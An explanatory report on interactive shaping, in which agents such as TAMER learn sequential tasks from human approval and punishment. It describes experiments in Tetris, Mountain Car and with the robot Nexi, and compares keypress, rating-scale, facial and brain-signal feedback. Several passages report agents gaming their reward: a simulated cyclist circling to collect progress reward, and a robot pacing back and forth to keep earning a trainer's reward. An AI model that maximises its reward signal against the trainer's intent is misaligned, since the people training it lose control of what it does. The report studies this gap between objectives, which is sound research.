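# Interactive shaping: teaching agents sequential tasks through human reward and punishment

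## What is interactive shaping, and what problem does it pose?

Interactive shaping is a way of teaching a computer program or a robot through approval and disapproval. A person, the *trainer*, watches the learner, the *agent*, carry out a task and signals whether its latest behaviour was good or bad. Software turns each signal into a positive or negative number, the *human reward*, and the agent learns from those numbers how to behave. Punishment here means negative human reward. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, set out the formal problem in 2009, and Knox wrote his 2012 doctoral dissertation on it. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), for example, is a method for learning from numerical feedback that people give in real time.

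One early experiment used the computer game Tetris, in which shapes made of four blocks fall one at a time into a grid. Full rows disappear, and the game ends when the pile rises past the top. The agent played while a human trainer watched. *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) reproduces the trainer's instructions. While one piece fell, the trainer judged where the agent had put the previous one, pressing "p" for a good placement and "n" for a bad one. Several presses made the judgement stronger, and the trainer could also press nothing. The instructions included two tips on strategy. The trainer should punish anything related to a habit they disliked in the agent. If a wanted move never came, the trainer should punish more and reward less until it did, and then reward it heavily. The session took about 15 minutes.

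In Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), nine people trained agents to play Tetris. At least a quarter of them could not program, and none were told anything about how the agent learned. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could train the agent to play any better. When Knox and Stone ran a standard algorithm that learned only from the game's score, it reached about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games.

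### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Tetris is a *sequential* task because each choice changes the situation the player faces next. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such tasks, and writing about interactive shaping uses its basic terms.

A *state*, $s$, is the situation the agent is in. In Tetris it is the pattern of filled cells together with the falling piece. $S$ is the set of all possible states. On a board of 10 by 20 cells, $S$ has more than $2^{200}$ members, so no trainer could comment on each one. An *action*, $a$, is something the agent can do, and $A$ is the set of actions. Knox and Stone's agent chose the final resting place of each piece, and a subroutine moved the piece left and right to get it there. A *state-action pair*, $(s,a)$, is a state together with the action the agent took in it. A Tetris trainer judges these pairs.

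A *policy*, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in every state, and learning a task means finding a good policy. Knox and Stone write it as a function $\pi: S \to A$, which assigns exactly one action to each state. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) uses the more general form, which gives each action a probability.

The agent's environment also has a *transition function*, $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In Tetris, the board after a placement is certain, but the next piece is drawn at random from seven types. The *reward function*, $R(s,a)$, assigns a number to each state-action pair. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes this function in advance, for instance giving one point per cleared line. This report calls it *coded reward*.

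A single reward covers only one moment. What an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on:

$$R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

The *discount factor*, $\gamma$, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a point of reward three steps away is worth $0.9^3$, or about 0.73 of a point now. At $\gamma = 1$ a point is worth the same however late it comes, while at $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters, and researchers call the agent *myopic*. Knox and Stone note in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014) that designers who work with coded reward rarely set $\gamma$ below 0.9.

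A *value function* is the return the agent can expect. The state-value function, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ after that. One equation links the two:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^\pi(s')$$

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, so an action can easily have a high reward but a low value. For example, a Tetris placement may clear a line but also bury an empty cell under a block, which makes that cell's row hard to clear for a long time.

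Together, $\{S, A, T, R, \gamma, D\}$ make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, where $D$ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An *optimal* policy has the highest achievable value in every state, and the six parts of the MDP determine the set of optimal policies.

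### The shaping problem

Knox and Stone's problem keeps most of this structure and changes where the evaluation comes from. The agent receives a sequence of states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and must choose an action $a_i$ at each. A trainer observes it. The trainer understands some measure of performance, fixed in advance, and occasionally sends a positive or negative number, $h_1, h_2, \dots$ These numbers are "correlated with the trainer's assessment of recent state-action pairs". The problem is how the agent can learn the best possible policy, by that measure of performance, from this information and nothing else. (In 2009 Knox and Stone called the signals "reinforcement"; they later settled on "human reward".)

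The trainer's signal is hard to learn from for three reasons. It is a single number, so it doesn't explain what was wrong with a bad move. It refers to recent state-action pairs but doesn't indicate which one the trainer had in mind. It is also only occasional, and when the trainer presses nothing, the agent can't tell whether the trainer is mildly satisfied, has stopped watching, or has quit because they are happy with the result. Knox and Stone therefore had their agent skip learning on those steps.

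The condition that the trainer's signal be "correlated" with their assessment is also weak. The original wording allows a negative correlation, so it would admit a trainer who punished good play and rewarded bad. *The Interactive Shaping Problem*, a web page from the same project, rules out that trainer with the wording "positively correlated". Even then, the assessment may be mistaken, and the signal can correlate with it while being inconsistent from one minute to the next.

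The trainer knows the measure of performance, but the agent never sees it. Knox and Stone concede that this leaves the agent's role "somewhat underconstrained", because it has to maximise something it cannot measure. The broader aim, according to the web page, is agents that people can shape to do any task, but researchers need a fixed measure to tell a good shaping algorithm from a poor one.

A coded reward would give the agent more to learn from, but it would also determine which policies are optimal. Suppose a trainer wanted a Tetris agent to build a tall tower on the left side of the board. A coded reward for cleared lines would conflict with the trainer's signals. Knox and Stone wanted the trainer to have full control, so they deleted $R$ from the MDP and called what remained MDP\R, a notation they took from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. As Knox and Stone (2008) write in *TAMER*, "Behavior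 is correct if and only if the human trainer deems it correct."

They also had practical reasons. Some rewards are hard to code. If a car has to stay on the road, avoid obstacles and go fast, for example, someone must decide how many points each goal is worth. When an agent serves a particular person, the right policy may depend on that person's tastes, which its programmers don't know.

The coded reward still played a part in the experiments, however. In Tetris the agent ignored it, but Knox and Stone told the trainers to aim for as many cleared lines as possible and scored the agents by lines cleared. This was sensible because it allowed comparison with agents that learned from the score, but it also means that the Tetris result bears on only one of the two uses of human reward that Knox and Stone distinguish in their 2014 article. A person can use human reward to *share knowledge* about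 a task whose goal is already fixed, or to *specify* the goal. The Tetris trainers did the first, so the result is weaker evidence about what happens when only the trainer knows the goal.

### Two meanings of "shaping"

The term "shaping" comes from psychology. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces it to "How to Teach Animals", an article by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, and describes shaping as the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response. The trainer rewards behaviour that roughly resembles the target, waits for it to become common, and then rewards only behaviour that is closer. *Functional equation modeling of adaptive operant-control systems via Matkowski fixed point theorem* recounts that when Skinner set out in 1943 to have pigeons guide missiles, he began by giving food for rough approximations and gradually became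 more specific about what earned it. Zoo keepers now use the technique to take blood samples from grizzly bears and chimpanzees.

In reinforcement learning, "shaping" more often means *reward shaping*, which need not involve a person watching. A designer adds an auxiliary reward $F$ to the coded reward $R$. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent trains on $R + F$, but the designer still judges it on $R$ alone. $F$ should speed up learning without changing the goal, but it can instead teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for progress towards its destination, and the cyclist rode in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly without arriving. That failure prompted the theory of potential-based reward shaping, which restricts $F$ to a form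 that provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

Knox and Stone say in a footnote that they use "shaping" in the psychologist's sense, since their agent never mixes human reward with coded reward. Bahrpeyma makes the same distinction in a classification 17 years later, describing human evaluative feedback as shaping "in its original behavioural sense" but classing TAMER, the framework behind the Tetris agent, as reward *replacement* because predicted human reward replaces the coded reward. Some agents that learn from people do use reward shaping, such as the one Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal built for a virtual kitchen, which learned from the sum of the trainer's reward and the environment's.

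Knox and Stone use "shaping" a little more loosely than psychologists do. They define it as training an agent interactively "through signals of positive and negative reinforcement", without requiring the successive approximations that are part of the psychological term. A Tetris trainer who held every placement to the same standard throughout training would still be shaping the agent. Knox and Stone did expect trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, but in 2009 this was a conjecture they had not tested.

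### What the trainer wants and what the agent maximises

In *Learning from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox (2012) asks how, and to what extent, agents can "harness the information contained in human-generated signals of reward" to learn sequential tasks. In the dissertation's abstract, he describes a solution as a mapping from human reward to an objective such that an agent maximising that objective generally behaves as the trainer desires.

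Interactive shaping involves two objectives, and much of the later work concerns the gap between them. The *task objective* is set by the trainer. It is what the trainer wants done, and people ultimately judge the agent by it. The *learning objective* is the quantity the agent's algorithm tries to maximise, such as the sum of all future human reward. The agent's designer chooses it, usually before any training begins. Knox and Stone stressed in 2014 that an agent can do very well on its learning objective and still perform the task poorly.

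Their example is a trainer who wants a robot to come to her. She rewards every action that fits this aim and no others. Suppose the robot starts five steps away, each step towards her earns 1, every other step earns 0, and the session ends when the robot arrives.

If the robot walks straight to the trainer, it collects 5 points and the points stop. If it alternates one step forward and one step back, it earns a point every second step indefinitely, and after eleven steps it has 6 points. With $\gamma = 1$, the best policy under the learning objective is therefore to pace up and down forever. Pacing is still better with mild discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is worth about 50, while the straight walk is worth about 4.9. At $\gamma = 0$, the robot compares only the next step's reward, finds that forward earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and walks directly to the trainer. The trainer's signals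 are the same in all three cases, and only the designer's choice of $\gamma$ differs.

She could have trained the agent better. If she had punished each backward step by 1, the pacing would net zero over each cycle, and the straight walk would win at $\gamma = 1$ as well. Whether the problem arises in practice is therefore an empirical question, which depends on how real people give reward and punishment and whether they adjust when the agent misbehaves.

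There is some evidence that the problem in this example also arises with real human feedback. Knox and Stone took recorded feedback from 19 people who had trained an agent on Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. They used each person's feedback to build a model that predicts human reward, then trained new agents to maximise the predicted reward. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, even though the agent always collected more predicted human reward per episode than it did at $\gamma = 0$. The trainers had given their feedback to myopic agents and might have trained an agent that looked ahead differently, so the result shows a mismatch between this feedback and the $\gamma = 1$ objective, but not that the problem is unavoidable.

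Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, report from informal observation that a trainer's objective is seldom one exact policy. Trainers accept a range of policies as good enough, and the range may widen when they get bored or narrow when the agent does better than expected.

### Approval compared with advice and demonstration

Knox and colleagues identify three ways a person who cannot program an agent can teach it: telling, showing and shaping. The three differ mainly in what the person must be able to do.

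Telling, or *advice*, means naming an action to take when some condition holds. (Najar and Chetouani use the term more broadly, for any teaching signal that the teacher can give without performing the task, including approval.) The adviser must know the right action and state it in a form the agent can use. In 2009 that often meant a scripting or programming language, because general language understanding was out of reach. This is a weaker reason to prefer approval now, since Bahrpeyma's review includes systems in which large pretrained models write and refine the reward code. Approval is still useful when a person can see that the agent has done badly but can't say why.

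Showing, or *demonstration*, means performing the task, with one's own body or at the agent's controls, while the agent records the state-action pairs. One advantage is that the agent may have a competent policy before it acts on its own. However, the person must be able to do the task, and some tasks are too hard for nearly everyone. Knox and Stone give the examples of flying a simulated helicopter and steering a robot with too many moving parts for any simple set of controls.

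To give approval, a person watches the agent, judges its behaviour and presses a key. Knox and colleagues write that "not everyone is an expert" but "everyone's a critic." They also argue that giving approval is less tiring than controlling the agent, since judging a performance should take less thought than giving one. This is plausible but rests on intuition, and Knox and Stone still described it as speculation in 2014. But the trainer has to be able to see what the agent is doing and recognise its quality within a short time. Knox and Stone left open how to handle tasks in which the behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results come late.

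This small effort gives the agent little information. After a punishment, it has evidence that one placement was bad, but it still has to find a better one among all the others. Najar and Chetouani distinguish this *evaluative* feedback from *corrective* feedback, in which the person also indicates what the agent should have done. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot teaching, reports promising results from combining the two. But trainers have to know the better action to give corrective feedback, which they don't need to know to press "n".

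## How does approval travel from the trainer to the agent?

Approval goes through several steps before it changes an agent's behaviour. The trainer sees on a display what has happened in the environment, judges it, and signals the judgement through an interface such as a keyboard. Software turns the signal into a time-stamped number, which a learning algorithm uses to adjust its predictions of human reward. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. That action changes the environment, and the loop starts again. Most of these steps lose information, though the trainer's judgement and the learning algorithm also add some.

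### One press, from the screen to the next move

The trainer and the agent receive different descriptions of the same situation, so some information is lost before the trainer gives any feedback. In Tetris, the trainer saw the whole board, while Knox and Stone's agent received a list of numerical features. These were calculated before and after each placement, and the agent learned from the difference between the two lists. If a trainer punishes a placement for a reason that the features don't capture, the agent can only connect the punishment with whatever features did change.

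A display can also fail to show the agent's action. In Mountain Car, the car may roll right while its engine pushes left, so a trainer who sees only the motion may reward the wrong choice. Knox and Stone drew a light blue bar on the car to show its acceleration. They advise other designers to let the agent communicate its action or intent, which they expect to produce better feedback than showing only how the state changes. They also told participants not to run the program over a remote connection, because lag might disrupt the results.

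The trainer's judgement adds information that the display doesn't contain. Someone who sees a Tetris piece cover a hole can foresee the trouble it will cause many moves later and disapprove within seconds. An agent that learns from the score has to work out much later which placement caused the trouble.

The interface then passes on little more than whether the judgement was positive or negative, when the trainer pressed the key and how many times. Even this could be lost in one version of the Tetris experiment, where keypresses reached the agent only while a particular window was on top. Participants found this easy to get wrong, so Knox and Stone marked a warning about it with five stars and told trainers to watch a number on the screen. If the number didn't change when they pressed a key, the agent wasn't receiving their feedback.

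Once per time step, the program collects the feedback that has arrived since the previous step. Tetris ran at less than one action per second, so trainers had time to judge each placement separately. In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assume that nobody responds in less than 200 milliseconds, so the agent would usually have acted again before a trainer could respond. The program therefore needs the time of each press as well as its sign, and it divides the credit among recent state-action pairs using an estimate of how long people take to respond.

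The learning algorithm compares the number with its own prediction and adjusts the prediction. Because the algorithm predicts from features, the adjustment also changes its predictions for other states with similar features. These predictions may be wrong, since the trainer has never given feedback on those states. When the agent acts on a wrong prediction, the trainer can see the mistake and respond straight away.

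If each key press is worth one unit and the software adds up repeated presses, pressing "n" three times while a Tetris piece falls counts as −3. Pressing each key once adds up to zero, which Knox and Stone's algorithm treats the same as no feedback. Researchers disagree about what it means when a trainer gives no feedback.

### Teaching the robot Nexi

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) applied the TAMER framework to Nexi, a wheeled humanoid robot at the MIT Media Lab. The trainer held a presentation remote and moved an object, the "training artifact", around the room. One button on the remote gave +1 and another gave −1. A third switched training on and off, so that the trainer could watch what Nexi had learned without changing it. A fourth switched training off and made the robot stay still, to avoid collisions.

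The learning algorithm received only two state features from this scene: the distance to the object in metres, and the object's angle from the direction the robot was facing. Software computed both from positions recorded by a motion-capture system. Nexi had four actions: turn left, turn right, move forward and stay still. Turns lasted 2.5 seconds and the other two actions lasted 1.5 seconds. At its intended speed, Nexi moved forward about 11 centimetres per step.

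The software assumes that each button press refers to behaviour between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. If the trainer presses the positive button three times while Nexi moves forward, and all three of those intervals fall within the same step, the step gets a label of 3, whereas a single press can give at most 1. The trainer seems to have pressed repeatedly, since the colour scales on the published maps of predicted reward run to 3 or more for one behaviour and to 5 or more for the other four. The project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement*, also describes Nexi as learning from the frequency of the feedback. But the number of presses depends partly on how long an action lasts. A turn leaves time for more presses than a move forward, so it could get a higher label even if the trainer liked both equally.

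To predict the reward for an action, the program averaged the labels from earlier occasions when Nexi had taken that action with the object in a similar position. If Nexi had taken the action $n$ times, the program used the nearest $\sqrt{n}$ occasions, rounded down, so after 17 left turns it averaged four labels. Averaging limited the effect of a mistaken press. The program also shrank each label towards zero according to how much the earlier position differed from the current one. Otherwise, a few harsh punishments early in training might have made Nexi avoid an action everywhere. When several actions had the same prediction, Nexi repeated its last action. It therefore changed actions less often, which left fewer moments when a press might refer to either of two actions.

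Knox, the first author, taught Nexi five behaviours separately. The algorithm was the same each time, and only the feedback and the object's movements differed.

| Behaviour | What Nexi should do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, approach it and stop just in front | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
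| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is near its front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move as if an object behind it were pushing it away | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Some sessions failed, nearly always because the trainer was mistaken about which state or action the algorithm was registering at that moment. Knox and colleagues call this a problem of transparency.

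One such problem was that Nexi's motors took time to respond when it changed from one action to another, so actions visibly started late. A trainer who pressed the positive button while the robot was still moving forward might therefore reward a turn that the algorithm had already started. Knox and colleagues chose the durations of 1.5 and 2.5 seconds so that each action would be visible for long enough to judge.

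A more common problem arose when the object left the range of the motion-capture cameras, because the software kept using its last known position. Suppose the cameras lost the object in front of Nexi and the trainer then carried it behind the robot. A trainer teaching "go to" would punish Nexi for moving forward, but the algorithm would record a punishment for moving towards an object in front, which is what the trainer wanted Nexi to do. Knox and colleagues left the sensors and the algorithm unchanged but added an alarm that sounded whenever the system couldn't locate the object, so the trainer knew when the robot's information was out of date.

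After that, the remaining four behaviours succeeded in consecutive sessions, each with less than 10 minutes of active training. Their success can't be attributed to the alarm alone, because by then Knox also had a better teaching strategy and another half day of practice. The study had only one trainer, who had designed the algorithm. It shows that a person can teach a robot several behaviours through reward alone, but not that the "ordinary, non-technical users" the Media Lab intended the system for could do it.

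Matching what the person sees to what the robot senses may help more generally. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment by Crick and others in which some people steered a robot using a video feed, and others saw only what the robot could perceive. The second group drove worse, but the robot learned better from their examples. Knox and colleagues also planned to have Nexi signal its next action, so that a trainer could punish a harmful action before it happened.

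### Spoken words and rating scales

A program that recognises a spoken "yes" or "no" can replace two buttons and leave the trainer's hands free. Freer speech could also convey the trainer's reasons, but it is hard to turn into reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) attributes this difficulty to imprecise wording and differences in how cultures use language.

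A rating scale lets a trainer express degree with a single signal. *Pref-GUIDE* contrasts the three values it attributes to TAMER, −1, 0 and 1, with a continuous range from −1 to 1. Those three values omit the larger numbers that Tetris trainers could send by pressing repeatedly. In *GUIDE* (2024), trainers set the continuous value by hovering a mouse over a window.

People may use rating scales inconsistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested this with 90 online workers, who rated three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each clip "good" or "bad", and half gave it a number from 0 to 10. Each worker rated 100 clips and then, without being told, rated the same 100 again. Workers with two options repeated their own judgement 76.3% of the time. Those with the scale gave exactly the same number only 25.2% of the time,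 but came within two points of it 77.7% of the time.

Even with a tolerance of two points, two random ratings from 0 to 10 agree only about 40% of the time, while two random choices between "good" and "bad" agree half the time. By that comparison, the scale does at least as well as good-or-bad feedback. It also took hardly any longer to use, at just under 30 minutes in both groups.

Differences between people are a bigger problem. When Yu and colleagues compared workers in pairs, the ratings differed significantly in 84% of pairs when workers used the scale and 58% when they had two options. One trainer may give a 6 as praise and another as criticism. Yu and colleagues addressed this with a filter that estimates which of a person's ratings are positive and which are negative, then rescales them. With the filter, ratings on the scale trained a robot better than two-option feedback did. However,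 the workers rated recorded clips at their own pace, which is easier than rating an agent as it moves.

Sliders can also record how strongly a person prefers one robot movement to another. In the user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), slider feedback led to better learning than a plain choice between the two movements. Users found the plain choice slightly easier and didn't think the slider was more expressive.

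### Facial expressions

Trainers press keys often at first and much less later, but they may keep reacting with facial expressions. Some early systems assigned fixed numbers to these expressions, such as 1 for a happy face and −1 for a sad one. One system used nine stickers on the person's face to help the software recognise the expressions.

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger study at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. Visitors aged 6 to 72 had up to 15 minutes to train a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario, while a camera recorded their faces. Of 561 participants, 498 provided usable data. The researchers told some participants that the agent would learn from their expressions as well as their keypresses. They also varied whether participants saw a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of family or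 friends in the same room. In all four resulting conditions, the agent actually learned only from keypresses, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult.

Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to tell from two seconds of video around each keypress whether the press was positive or negative. They tested it only on people whose videos it hadn't trained on. It was right 66% of the time for people with neither the leaderboard nor the instruction about faces, and 78% of the time for people with both. Random guessing scored about 50%. The leaderboard and the instruction each made faces more expressive, and Li and colleagues think that people who had heard about the facial feedback exaggerated their expressions. The 66% figure is therefore the better guide to spontaneous reactions.

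Li and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn from these predictions by replaying the recorded sessions with each keypress replaced by the network's guess. In the condition with 78% accuracy, the agents reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when they received the true sign of every keypress. Both scores are low for a game in which finishing a level earns 100 points. In the other three conditions, the predictions were only a little better than random feedback.

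The replay also suggests that reducing feedback to a plus or minus loses useful information. Performance in all conditions rose and then fell, apparently because trainers moved on to harder behaviours, such as picking up mushrooms, that earned no points. Agents that learned from the original numbers recovered, but those that learned only from the signs did not. The original numbers reflected both the count and the timing of presses, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

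This was an easier test than real use would be. The keypresses already marked the moments when a facial expression was likely to be meaningful, and the trainers were reacting to an agent that learned from keypresses. A program that relied on the face alone would have to determine when an expression was feedback. Li and colleagues point out that someone might smile for reasons unrelated to the agent. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) adds that recognising an expression may cause a delay.

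### Brain signals

Brain signals require no movement, so people who can't easily speak or press a button could use them to train an agent. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews this work. Most of it uses electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp measure voltage. When a person notices an error, the voltage typically shows a negative peak within about 300 milliseconds and a positive one within about 500. Researchers call this pattern an error-related potential.

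A program has to turn the pattern into a number, and there is no agreed way to do it. Many systems send −1 when they detect an error. One sent −0.5 or −1 depending on how serious the error was, and another sent 0. If the program detects no error, it can send +1 or nothing.

Detecting feedback in brain signals is unreliable. Poole and Lee report average accuracies of 67% and 73% in two of the studies. In a simulated navigation task, where the agent also had a simple coded reward, brain signals generally helped if accuracy was above 65% and worked worst at around 60%. A later method kept only the feedback that its model classified with high confidence, and improved learning even when accuracy was 55 to 60%.

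Another approach is to pass the uncertainty on to the agent. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, estimated the probability $p$ that a brain signal indicated an error and used $1-p$ as the reward. An action with a 90% estimated chance of being an error therefore still earns 0.1, and the brain signal never produces a punishment. They added this reward to a coded one for success and collisions and trained a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 0% with the coded reward alone and 54% with a more detailed coded reward. The result suggests that an agent can learn from signals this noisy, although the signals came from an earlier experiment in which 12 people watched a different robot. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related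 Human Brain Signals* (2025) also reports faster learning on an arm with seven joints, though the size of the gain depends on the weight given to the brain signal.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses infrared light to measure changes in blood flow in the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG but is much slower. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) give the signal's delay as 5 to 7 seconds, in which a Mountain Car agent would take more than 30 actions. They recorded 25 people who watched or controlled agents in three tasks, and trained programs to tell good agent performance from bad. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 67%. With three levels of performance it was 46%. Both scores rose after the programs had trained on a small sample of data from the person being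 tested, so a new trainer would probably need a calibration session.

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, helped train a simulated robot arm with a signal decoded from fNIRS recordings of 21 people. The signal sped up learning when it adjusted the agent's estimates of action values, but made little or no difference when it adjusted the reward. It is doubtful whether the signal counts as approval, because the labels used to train the decoder measured how close each action was to a near-optimal policy's choice, and Santaniello and colleagues assumed that the person watching would agree with that policy. If someone wanted the robot to behave differently, the decoder would have been trained on the policy's standard instead of theirs.

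## How does an agent turn delayed feedback into a policy?

Knox and Stone built the TAMER framework (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) to solve the shaping problem. A TAMER agent uses the trainer's feedback to build a *reward model*, a function that predicts the human reward for any state-action pair. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward, without estimating the reward for later actions. This is much simpler than ordinary reinforcement learning, but it relies on two assumptions about trainers.

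### Two premises about the trainer

The first premise is that trainers consider long-term effects before they give feedback, like the Tetris trainer who disapproves of a covered hole because it will cause trouble later. Knox and colleagues gave the example of checkers, in which a person can punish a bad move at once, even if it loses no pieces, while a coded reward typically stays at 0 until the game ends.

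In reinforcement learning terms, the trainer's numerical feedback is more like an action value, $Q$, than a reward. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues compare human reward to a slightly delayed, noisy sample of the return the trainer expects to follow from the behaviour. The trainer's expectations may be wrong, though they should improve as the trainer gets to know the task. If human reward already accounts for future consequences, an agent that added up future human reward would count those consequences more than once.

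The second premise is that feedback is delayed only as long as the trainer takes to judge what the agent did and communicate that judgement. The agent can therefore attribute a key press to something it did in the previous second or so and ignore the rest of its history.

If both premises hold, the agent's problem becomes one of *supervised learning*, which means learning from labelled examples. The state-action pair is the example, and the human reward is its label. Knox and Stone treat the trainer as having a reward function, $H(s,a)$, and write the agent's model of it as $\hat{H}(s,a)$. The model doesn't have to predict the exact numbers. It only has to put the actions in each state in the right order:

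$$\hat{H}(s,a_1) > \hat{H}(s,a_2) \iff H(s,a_1) > H(s,a_2)$$

This matters because training is short and each adjustment is small, so the predictions may never get close to the trainer's actual numbers. An agent that always takes the action with the highest prediction will still behave as it would with a perfect model.

$H$ is an idealisation, since Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved. They therefore recommend learning methods that update after each piece of feedback and give recent feedback more weight. Knox and colleagues also found that human reward has to be modelled as a function of state-action pairs. When they modelled it as a function of the state alone, the agent learned nothing appreciable. They explain that the trainer would then have to get a huge number of states into the right order. With pairs, the trainer only has to make sure that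 the best action in each state has the highest predicted reward.

Under the first premise, a TAMER trainer has to show which action is right in each situation, as Knox and colleagues acknowledged in 2013. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER learns a bad policy from a trainer who rewards only immediate results. Suppose a Mountain Car trainer gave feedback only when the car reached the top of the hill. The agent would learn that the last few pushes were good, but nothing about the earlier swing backwards that built up the momentum. An agent that looked ahead could learn from a trainer who rewarded only reaching the goal.

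### Learning from one judgement at a time

TAMER has three modules. The credit assigner matches feedback to the recent state-action pairs it refers to, the supervised learner adjusts the reward model, and the action selector selects the next action. In Tetris, credit assignment is trivial because all feedback the trainer gives while one piece falls counts towards the placement of the previous piece.

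The simplest reward model is linear. The program describes each state-action pair by a list of numerical features, $f$, and gives each feature a weight. The predicted reward is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights:

$$\hat{H}(s,a) = w \cdot f = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Knox and Stone used 22 features for Tetris in 2008, including the ten column heights, the maximum column height, the differences in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). For every legal placement of the falling piece, the agent works out how each feature would change and uses the changes as $f$. It doesn't know which piece will come next.

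All the weights start at zero. When the trainer gives feedback $h$, the program compares it with the prediction and moves the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot f)\,f$$

The step size, $\alpha$, controls how far the weights move. Suppose a placement creates one hole and makes the tallest column two cells taller, and the trainer presses the negative key three times. The prediction was 0, so the error is −3. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and we ignore the other features, the weight for holes becomes −0.03 and the weight for the tallest column becomes −0.06.

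The trainer may have disliked only the hole, but the agent attributes more of the punishment to height because height changed more. Later feedback can correct this. If the trainer rewards a placement that adds height without making a hole, the weight for height moves back towards zero while the weight for holes does not change. The agent also generalizes to boards it has never seen, since it now predicts a lower reward for any placement that creates a hole.

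In each time step, the basic algorithm does the following:

1. Add up the feedback that has arrived since the previous step.
2. If the total is not zero, compare it with the predicted reward and adjust the weights.
3. Observe the new state and predict the reward for each available action.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction, and keep its features for the next update.

The Tetris agent must choose its next placement before the trainer has judged the last one, so it can repeat a mistake once before the punishment takes effect.

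Existing reinforcement-learning programs need few changes to work this way. Knox and Stone give a recipe for converting Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns action values. After each step, Sarsa(λ) calculates the error

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the coded reward and $(s',a')$ is the next state-action pair. Replacing $r$ with $h$ and setting $\gamma$ to 0 leaves $h - Q(s,a)$, which is TAMER's error with $Q$ in the role of $\hat{H}$. The other changes are to always take the action with the highest prediction, to skip the update when $h$ is 0, to stop passing each error back to earlier steps, and to consider lowering $\alpha$ to 0.01 or less. TAMER is therefore equivalent to myopic reinforcement learning on human reward. Knox and Stone also advise scaling the features to similar ranges, probably because the agent gets so few examples and makes such small adjustments.

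### Why the agent tries new actions

Always taking the action with the highest prediction is called *greedy* selection. This is risky in ordinary reinforcement learning because an agent may settle on a mediocre action and never discover a better one, so programmers usually make the agent take some actions at random. TAMER also permits random actions, but almost all TAMER agents up to 2013 were greedy.

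Greedy agents still explore because the trainer can punish them. Suppose three actions all have a predicted reward of 0. The agent picks one at random and the trainer punishes it. That action's predicted reward falls below 0, so the next time the agent is in a similar state, it tries one of the other two. If the trainer punishes that one as well, the agent tries the last.

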